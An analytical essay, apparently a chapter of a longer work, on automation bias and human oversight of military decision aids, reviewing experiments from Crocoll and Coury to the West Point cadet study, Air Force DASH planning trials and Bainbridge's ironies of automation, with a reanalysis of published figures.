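
Some decision aids report what they have detected and leave the choice to the operator, while others also recommend a choice. Both kinds work about equally well when they are right, but a wrong recommendation usually does more harm than a wrong report.

Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared two kinds of decision aid in a simulated air defence task, in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some received status information about each aircraft, and others received a recommendation. Both kinds of aid helped when they were accurate, but wrong recommendations harmed decisions much more than wrong status information did.

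Manzey and colleagues report that Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar result with pilots whose aircraft iced up in flight. The right response depends on whether the ice is on the wings or the tailplane. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots responded correctly more often with either aid than without one when the aid was accurate, and less often when it was inaccurate. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response, although the pilots could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit.

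Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied this question in a command task in which participants matched friendly units to enemy targets, a task similar to what Maven now does when it proposes strike assets. One version of the aid only supplied information. Three others gave increasing support for the decision itself, up to naming a single best choice. As in the other experiments, every version helped when it was right and made decisions less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best choice.

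A wrong recommendation probably does more harm than wrong information because it merges several judgements into one. An officer who reads "descending, no IFF reply" can ask whether the altitude is correct and what else might explain the missing reply, but one who reads "engage" has to work out which facts led to the recommendation before questioning any of them. If a single wrong input caused the error, the recommendation doesn't show which one.

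Planning software can influence people before they have formed a view of their own. In *Enroute Flight Planning*, Smith, Layton and McCoy (1990) set out to develop design principles for planning systems that cooperate with their users. They later tested several designs with airline pilots who had to change their route in flight. In some versions, the pilots sketched alternative routes or set constraints for the computer to satisfy. In another, the computer proposed a complete route. In a case where the computer's plan was poor, pilots who saw it at the start were more likely to accept it than pilots who had begun by sketching routes. Sketching a route requires pilots to look at the weather along it, which gives them something to compare with the computer's plan. Without that preparation, they have to search the finished plan for faults.

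Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of the form of advice. Their three aids ranged from one that only diagnosed the fault to one that also carried out the whole repair once the user approved it. Six, seven and five people out of 14 followed the wrong diagnosis, with the lowest number for the most automated aid. Groups that small could hide a real difference, but a better explanation is that all three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis in the same words. Even the simplest aid gave users a conclusion rather than only the evidence. The gap in the other experiments may come from giving a conclusion, more than from anything the software does afterwards.

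The amount of automation affected how thoroughly students checked a diagnosis when checking was hard. For a simple fault, two readings were enough to test the diagnosis, and students looked at an average of 98 percent of what they needed. The hardest faults also required them to intervene in the system and watch how it reacted. For these faults, the average fell to 91 percent, and students with the most automated aid skipped more steps than the others. They mostly looked at the readings but left out the interventions. An operator might likewise check a second display routinely but not make the radio call that would settle an aircraft's identity.

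### Choosing which Tomahawk to redirect

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, compared a ranked list with a filtered one for a missile whose target can be changed after launch. Earlier Tomahawk cruise missiles flew to the target planners had set before launch, but an operator can redirect the newer version until shortly before impact. If an urgent target appears, someone has to decide which missile to divert from its original task.

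In the test, the operator had between 8 and 16 missiles in flight to choose from. The choice is hard to make mentally because a missile has to be able to reach the new target in time, and redirecting it leaves its old target uncovered. One version of the display ranked the candidates, with the computer's recommendation at the top. The other only filtered out missiles that could not do the job and left the operator to compare the rest. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the ranked display is at about level 4 and the filtered one at level 3.

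Operators decided faster with the ranking, but when it was wrong they chose less accurately than operators who had no ranking. The designers removed the ranking and kept the filter.

Having the software filter missiles without ranking them gives up some speed, which matters when a missile is burning fuel and a target may move. The choice makes sense if the ranking will sometimes be wrong and the operator has time to compare the missiles. It would make less sense with 60 missiles than with 16, since no one could compare 60 unaided in a few minutes. Filtering also doesn't remove the risk, because if the software wrongly excludes a missile, the operator never sees it and makes an omission error instead of a commission error. The clear advantage of filtering is that it depends on facts an engineer can test, such as range and remaining fuel. A ranking also has to weigh those facts against one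 another, and a commander may reasonably weigh them differently.

The ranking biased a decision that was itself a revision. A missile that can change course gives a commander more time to use new information, but if software proposes the new course, the commander can make a new error while correcting an old one.

### Why steady accuracy makes errors harder to catch

If a good record reduces checking, errors should be hardest to catch in systems that seldom make them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested a version of this with people who flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched an automated engine monitor. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower periods for others. The group with the varying monitor caught 82 percent of its failures, while the group with the constant one caught 33 percent. People caught failures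 efficiently when they had only the engine monitor to watch, which strongly supports the attentional account.

Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in their command task, where the aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, a wrong recommendation did more damage than wrong information. At 60 percent, both did damage. People who use an aid that fails 40 percent of the time see regular errors that remind them to check for themselves.

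None of this is a reason to prefer a less reliable machine. Suppose an aid is wrong 10 times in 100 and its operators catch 70 percent of the errors, so three get through. If engineers reduce the errors to two in 100, fewer get through than before even if operators catch none. But if engineers reduce them only to four in 100, and operators relax and catch only 20 percent, 3.2 get through, slightly more than at the start. Less careful checking can therefore cancel a modest gain in reliability but not a large one, although a large gain leaves the human reviewer contributing very little.

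People can become less careful with an aid after only a short run of correct advice. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues showed half the students five correct diagnoses before the critical error and the other half 20. Students with the longer experience were not more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20, a difference that was not significant. A few hours of training with an aid that was always right may already have been enough to make students less careful.

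Seeing the aid fail once had a much larger effect. Nine of the 44 students with no experience of a failure made the error, against two of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone had heard in training that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it, but seeing it fail prevented errors that this warning had not. The stated trust of the students who saw the failure recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, yet they still checked 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent among students who had seen no failure. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, whereas a military crew may work with a system for years. It is unknown whether one early failure still keeps an operator careful after six months of accurate advice.

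The students also found out about the early failure. A target analyst whose software has been wrong several times does not get the benefit if nobody noticed the errors.

### Time pressure

Operators with little time have a reason to rely on the machine, because its advice is immediate and checking it takes time. People in a hurry also tend to stick to one way of solving a problem, even a poor one. If operators usually follow the aid, time pressure will tend to reinforce that practice.

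The way the software divides up the available time seems to matter, as well as the amount. In the life-support simulation, the most automated aid carried out the whole repair as soon as the student approved its diagnosis. Students with this aid sent off the correct repair in an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds for those with the two less automated aids, although the diagnosis they had to check was identical. Students with the most automated aid appear to have accepted the diagnosis sooner because approving it was the only step left for them to do.

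Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version of the simulation with an aid that acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval. Participants with that aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than participants whose aid only recommended actions. Manzey and colleagues caution that the comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups differed in time pressure and practice had a strong effect. One explanation is that operators gain no time by checking less, since the aid will not act any earlier if they stop.

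Under management by consent, the system does not fire while the operator hesitates, but an operator with other tasks waiting can approve the shot just to get it out of the way. A veto window, after which the system fires unless the operator has stopped it, at least gives the operator some time that rushing cannot shorten, though Patriot's is probably too short for that to help much.

### Experiments with current AI systems

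Older aids produced a label, a short instruction or a ranked list, while language models answer in fluent prose, give reasons and respond to follow-up questions. Despite these differences, experiments so far suggest the same basic pattern for both, with people doing better than they would alone when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave nearly 1,400 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even though it was sometimes wrong. Further experiments added time pressure, and then payment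 for correct answers with feedback on each one. These changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy.

The feedback result is a partial exception to what Manzey and colleagues found. Their students became much more careful after a single visible failure, whereas feedback on every puzzle did not remove the effect of bad advice. An important difference is that students working with the life-support system could check the diagnosis against a reading on the screen, while someone who doubts an assistant's answer to a puzzle has to solve the puzzle to check it.

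Expertise gives limited protection, as it did in the earlier studies. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with planted errors was presumably larger.

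Neither experiment used a weapon system, and neither used soldiers, although an experiment at West Point did. The error rates from these two experiments will not carry over to a command post. The direction of the effect is much more stable than its size, which varies a great deal even within one laboratory. In two earlier experiments by Manzey's group with the life-support task, 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 percent in the other.

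Nearly all the older experiments assume that a trustworthy second source exists, and this assumption carries over least well to military command. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, the pilots in icing conditions could feel the aircraft, and the life-support readings always showed the true state of the valves. Checking the raw data is good advice under those conditions. A Maven user, however, sees drone video, signals intelligence and stored maps through the same platform that produces the recommendation. An out-of-date map entry may have shaped both the recommendation and the display that the user would check it against. If so, the two will agree, and even a careful user who looks at everything and takes it in will approve the wrong target.

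Language models add a practical difficulty because their summaries take a long time to check. An operator can check a diagnosis of a stuck valve with two readings, but an analyst who asks a model to summarise forty intelligence reports can find out what the summary left out only by reading the reports, which takes about as long as working without it. The students using the life-support system began to skip steps when a check needed two extra actions, so few analysts under pressure are likely to read all forty reports.

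## Experiments on soldiers who may change their answer

In most laboratory studies of automation bias, people see the machine's advice before they decide. An officer who sees the software's advice only after labelling an aircraft has to give up a decision to follow conflicting advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, put future US Army officers in this situation and counted how often they changed their minds.

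### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or an enemy. Three features gave the answer: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each cadet played ten test rounds, which worked as follows:

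1. The cadet had 10 or 7 seconds to label the aircraft. In five easier rounds, the visible features were enough to settle the answer. In five harder ones, one feature was completely hidden.
2. A recommendation appeared from a supposed team-mate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The cadet read either that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training for these conditions, or that its testing and training were still under way.
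3. The cadet saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it.

In about one in nine rounds, participants received no recommendation and their first answer was final. The researchers randomised the adviser's identity, its description and whether its advice was right.

The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

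In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the adviser had extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that its testing was unfinished. They changed their answer about as often with AI advisers (6.5 percent) as with human advisers (6.1 percent). Among the matched civilians, neither the amount of testing nor the type of adviser had a statistically significant effect.

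These switching rates are uncertain. Kahn and colleagues report overall rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians in their summary statistics, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in their results, and they do not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the testing record as well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, but it did not help them, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who reads that a new targeting tool has passed its tests is in much the same position, unless someone can show how the tool performed in conditions like those the officer faces.

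### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often people gave in to wrong advice, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds does not fit that description.

The 236 cadets played 2,360 rounds. Eight rounds in nine came with advice, half of the advisers were AI, and half of the rounds were easy, so about 524 easy rounds should have had AI advice of any kind. The reported total is 516. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, and the reported total is 1,592. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these rounds. In an example screen in the appendix, an analyst calls an aircraft friendly after the participant has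 already done so, which confirms that advice could agree with the first answer.

If about half of the advice was wrong, the results look like this:

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds, as reported | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
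| Rejected right advice, as reported | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all rounds, as reported | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of rounds with right advice | 89% | 90% |

The paper's regression supports this reading. It covers only easy rounds with wrong AI advice, where the estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3 percent for cadets (confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3 percent). The intervals do not overlap, so the main finding holds, but both rates are about twice as high as the headline figures.

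Even these rates probably understate how easily people gave up a right answer, because some participants who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake. During practice, cadets labelled 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 10 percent of the time and civilians about 35 percent. These two figures are only illustrative because the test, unlike the practice, had a time limit.

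### The evidence on algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians each rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. They conclude that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias, but this result is much less secure.

The study counted cadets as following advice only when they changed their answers to match it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, learned that the AI agreed, and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. That would explain why "rejections" make up about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice.

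Practice scores give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, right advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds. Real rejections could then be at most 11 percent of the 516 rounds, instead of 44 percent, and the maximum for civilians would be about 24 percent. The two groups might have differed considerably in how often they rejected right advice, and readers could not tell from the published figures.

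Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. This caution is fair for people who disagreed with the advice, but it does not cover those who agreed with it all along.

The poor quality of the advice is another reason to doubt that any of this was algorithm aversion. The adviser was right half the time on a choice between two labels, which is no better than a coin toss. Cadets who never changed an answer would have done better than cadets who always followed the advice, though they could not have known this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds.

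A clearer test of aversion to AI advice compares the AI with a human analyst who has the same description and record. Cadets changed their answers about equally often for both, so they showed no particular aversion to machine advice or preference for it.

### Why cadets resisted wrong advice better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets scored higher than the civilians on AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. They were also more sceptical that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed with that claim than agreed, while civilians who agreed clearly outnumbered those who disagreed.

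The detailed results are evidence against AI education as the main cause. In the regression, neither a person's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted whether they followed wrong advice. Cadets also changed their answers less often than civilians when the adviser was human (6.1 percent of rounds, compared with 11.1 percent), so whatever protected them seems to have applied to advice in general.

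One possible explanation is skill at the task. The civilians were right 52 percent of the time in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible labels, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with an answer. Practice accuracy did not predict errors in the regression either, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the much larger nine-country sample from which the civilians came, people who did better in practice were less likely to change their answers.

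If skill is the explanation, the result may not hold for tasks in which officers are less sure of themselves. A cadet who can recognise a wing tip has independent grounds for doubting the adviser, but an officer approving a building as a target from a database entry and a blurred image may be closer to the civilians' position.

The two groups also took part three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The results with human advisers offer some support for their argument, because a change in attitudes to AI should mainly have affected the AI rounds.

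Other limits are harder to dismiss. The cadets were students, about 23 years old on average, not serving officers, and they volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. They also had nothing else to attend to, unlike a crew in a busy operations room.

The design also leaves out omission errors. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment cannot show whether a cadet who had mislabelled an aircraft would have noticed the mistake without advice. It also cannot show how many of those who changed their answers would have done so if they had reconsidered without advice.

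### Experience with AI and the willingness to switch

The civilians' data came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. It tested whether knowing a little about AI makes people rely on it too much, an idea drawn from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate what they know.

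Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated how likely people were to change their answer after AI advice. The probability was 20 percent at the bottom of the scale, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top. They describe the least experienced people as slightly averse to algorithms, those in the middle as prone to automation bias, and the most experienced as relying on AI appropriately.

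The curve shows how often people switched their answers after any AI advice, right or wrong, not how often they made a mistake, so the labels are hard to justify from the curve alone. People at the top switched even less than those at the bottom, yet only those at the bottom are called averse. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing whether they switched at the right times.

Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that experience with AI helps people revise well. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, they looked at the switches that either corrected a mistake or created one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This is better evidence than the curve, although it concerns only one part of the sample.

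The drop at the high end of the curve is also less certain, because three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 and relatively few people had higher scores. Based on the published coefficients, the 16 percent figure appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the same coefficients give about 19 percent, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale.

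The fitted curve does not explain the West Point result either. It peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale. If experience with AI were what mattered, the cadets should have been among the people most ready to switch. The simple averages in the nine-country data peak earlier, near 0.22, which would put the cadets past the peak, as Kahn and colleagues suppose. The prediction for the cadets therefore depends on which version of the curve is used.

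The adviser's description also affected how often participants switched in the full nine-country sample. They switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when told that the adviser had extensive testing, but more often for the AI when testing was unfinished. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an untrained human to make more mistakes than an untrained machine. Since the human and the AI were equally accurate, the preference for the well-tested human is a modest sign of algorithm aversion. Its reversal for the less tested advisers suggests that the public has no settled dislike of machine advice.

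### What serving officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a survey of people much closer to real command. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate how much they trusted AI in a series of hypothetical cases. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from this group.

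Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features of the scenario varied at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept over it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated nine such scenarios from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

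Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 in scenarios with the highest death toll. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

These officers seem unlikely to accept whatever a machine tells them, but their stated distrust does not show that they would catch its mistakes, because they had no task to perform and no decision to revise. In the West Point regression, people's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

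The scenarios also told officers how precise the system was and how many civilians it had killed, which a commander does not know at the moment of decision. Lushenko therefore shows which facts officers would want before trusting a system. By implication, they should reconsider if they find evidence that it is less precise than they thought or that it is killing civilians. Lushenko does not show whether they would notice such evidence under pressure and act on it. Their preference for precision could even make revision less likely, since people tend to check a reliable system less.

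### The Air Force's planning trials

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The trials are called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies build the tools in about two weeks, and the battle managers use them in simulated operations. Unlike the aircraft pictures, the advice here is a plan or a choice of weapon, which a user can accept, reject or alter.

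In the first trial, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. With the software they dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, Breaking Defense reported. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since they used the software second.

In the second trial, in July 2025, battle managers chose a weapon for a given target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the software gave them a ranked list to choose from, often with reasons for the ranking. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said the software's error rate was similar to that of humans. About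 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and he said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's plans were not necessarily workable. Its mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

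Checking the AI's plans would reduce its speed advantage. The human staff needed a little over five minutes per plan and the AI less than a second. If an expert spends one minute looking for subtle mistakes in each AI plan, the combined process is about five times faster than the staff instead of 400 times. A commander who expects the full 400 will press the expert to skip the check.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that by the third trial, in September 2025, the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, so it overstates the advantage of software in general. It is still strong evidence that a good planning tool can outperform trained staff working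 without one.

Results like these suggest that whether overriding the software helps depends on how accurate it is. Suppose a battle manager reviews 100 plans from the best tool and rejects all three bad ones, but also ten good ones by mistake. If the battle manager replaces all 13 with plans of the usual human quality, about 93 of the 100 will be viable, down from 97 without intervention. With a tool that is right only 70 percent of the time, a reviewer who rejects all 30 bad plans and ten good ones, and replaces them in the same way, raises the number of viable plans from 70 to about 79. A battle manager therefore needs to know which tool produced the plans.

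Participants in the trials could revise the AI's recommendations, and at least some did. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more as she used it. The published accounts do not show how often participants changed or rejected a recommendation, or whether the result was better when they did. Nguyen's growing trust could therefore mean that she had learned when the tool was reliable, or that she was checking it less.

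The third trial also left out much of what makes plans go wrong. Its simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced events such as airfield closures by hand. Such an announcement could test revision if it made a crew's finished plan unworkable. It would be useful to know how quickly crews then dropped an AI plan compared with one they had made themselves.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, from different companies, into one process. One identified what was in the area, another matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and a third drafted plans. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team could now complete five or six assignments in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. That leaves about ten minutes for each. Linking the tools also makes it harder to correct a bad plan,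 because the plan may come from a wrong identification that another company's tool made two steps earlier.

In the trial that came closest to testing revision, a member of the US Space Force led the crew. The organisers changed the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, during the operation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that researchers also collected data on the participants' mental workload and decision-making. With a record of each recommendation, the battle manager's response and the final outcome, the Air Force could distinguish useful corrections from unnecessary ones. The evidence would come from serving personnel doing a task much closer to their own work than one using pictures of aircraft.

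## What operators lose when they watch instead of act

The West Point cadets who rejected wrong advice could usually see the wing tips for themselves, and Skitka's students had gauges that were always right. An operator who has only been watching may have no comparable way to check the system. To overrule a hostile label on a track responsibly, a Patriot operator needs to know where the aircraft came from, what else is flying nearby and how the system arrived at the label. If the software has handled all of this for the past two hours, the operator may be willing to overrule the label but have no good grounds for doing so.

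The out-of-the-loop problem arises when operators watch a system instead of acting. It differs from automation bias because an operator may distrust the machine completely and still not know what to do instead, so warnings against trusting computers too much will not help. Manzey and colleagues divide the problem into a loss of situation awareness and a loss of manual skill. An operator can lose awareness during a single watch and regain it after a few minutes of catching up, but skill fades more slowly and returns only with practice.

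### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly the abnormal cases, which are also the hard ones. By the time someone has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer other tasks. But the machine has been doing the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

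An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the results of their actions, because an odd reading could come from a fault in the plant or from their own mishandling. An out-of-practice air defence officer who gets no answer to a radio warning might likewise wonder whether the aircraft is ignoring the call or the call went out on the wrong frequency.

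Operators' knowledge also fades. People retrieve facts more easily when they use them often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

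Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the situation, which Bainbridge calls working storage. It consists mostly of conclusions, such as what the process will probably do next and what the operator plans to do about it, and it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Patriot's veto window is about 15 seconds. The comparison is rough, since an air picture differs from a chemical plant, but an operator who has not been following events has little chance of catching up in that time.

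Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log does not ensure that operators pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

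Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, the engineers Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The pilots had not noticed the problem, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it over the Pacific. Data-fusion software could hide a problem in a similar way if it settles every disagreement between sensors before anyone sees it.

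Bainbridge's argument has a limit that matters for air defence. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, even an operator who has been in control all along has no useful picture of it. She concluded that such cases need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process at all. Keeping people involved therefore helps most when earlier events offer some clue to what is happening, as when an airliner has been climbing steadily from a known airport for several minutes.

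### Endsley and Kiris's test

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a conclusion. They worked under one of five arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the expert system did | Nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing | 1 |
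| Decision support | Recommended an option | 4 |
| Consent | Chose an option and acted if the person agreed | 5 |
| Veto | Chose an option and acted unless the person objected | 6 |
| Full automation | Chose and acted alone | 10 |

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had been working under full automation took longer than those who had been deciding by hand, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Participants lost less awareness under intermediate levels of automation than under full automation. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of cockpit automation, also notes this benefit of intermediate automation.

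The loss was in comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) summarises the finding that people who process information passively can still perceive the basic facts but understand less of what the changes mean. A supervisor who asked a passive operator only what was on the screen would get the right answers and might conclude that the operator was ready to take over.

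This experiment separates the out-of-the-loop problem from automation bias better than most. The expert system gave no advice after it failed, so participants had nothing to over-trust. The delay must have come from what they did not know or had not been thinking about. In a real command post, the two problems would often occur together, because a faulty system may keep producing confident recommendations.

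The finding also complicates the assurance that a human is "in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises the loop as a metaphor for decision systems, distinguishes a control loop from an information loop and places Endsley and Kiris's concern in the information loop. Admiral Cooper's assurance about who makes the final decisions covers only the control loop.

### Which part of the task to keep

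If watching is the problem, one remedy is to give the operator part of the work. Kaber and Endsley tested this with their own ten-level scale of automation. The scale divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and each level specifies whether the person, the computer or both perform each function.

Thirty students used the automation in a simple simulation. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards a deadline at the centre of the screen, and the students had to eliminate as many as possible before they reached it. They could not eliminate them all, so they had to choose. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times and left the students to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the display three times and asked the students what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

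The students dealt with the most boxes when they decided on a strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together, which Kaber and Endsley thought might have overloaded them. Whether the person or the computer then selected an option made no significant difference. The worse performance when both generated options is relevant to software that proposes courses of action alongside a staff's own ideas, since reading and comparing the computer's options is extra work.

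In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber report that people gained most from automation that carried out their decisions while it worked, but recovered less well when it failed. People seem to learn things by carrying out a decision that they would otherwise miss. For example, an officer who radios a strike order to a unit may hear that friendly troops are near the target. If the officer instead sends the order by clicking a button on a targeting screen, they will learn this only if the software has the information.

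Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined different levels of automation with adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between person and computer during the task. Intermediate levels gave people better situation awareness but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload, and low levels of automation produced the best performance. Better awareness may still be useful when someone might need to revise a decision, because it can make no visible difference until something goes wrong. But a designer who measures only awareness cannot assume that better decisions will follow.

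Two studies with pilots suggest that even a small part in the decision can help. In research at NASA, Dao, Brandt and colleagues had pilots resolve conflicts between aircraft on collision courses. Pilots who could change the computer's proposed manoeuvre had better situation awareness than those who simply carried it out. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which twelve pilots tracked a symbol, monitored a display and attacked targets. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. In another, the pilot released the weapon and the computer did the rest. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster on the separate monitoring task.

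The second result supports management by consent, but it covers only alertness. As far as the published summary shows, every target the computer found was meant to be attacked, so the experiment cannot show whether the more alert pilots would have caught a wrong identification.

Automation can also improve awareness. Parasuraman (2009) reports an experiment in which people supervised several unmanned vehicles at once. With automation, they noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and had a lower workload than without it. Automation that came on only when a person began to miss changes helped more than automation that was always on.

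The most likely explanation for the conflict is workload. A person operating one vehicle learns about it by controlling it, but a person operating several may be too busy with one to notice what the others are doing. Bainbridge describes a similar earlier result, in which people performed better with manual control when running a single process but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. No single level of automation is likely to suit a Patriot crew both on a quiet night, when it has too little to do, and in a mass raid, when it has far too much.

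### Does more automation always cost more at failure?

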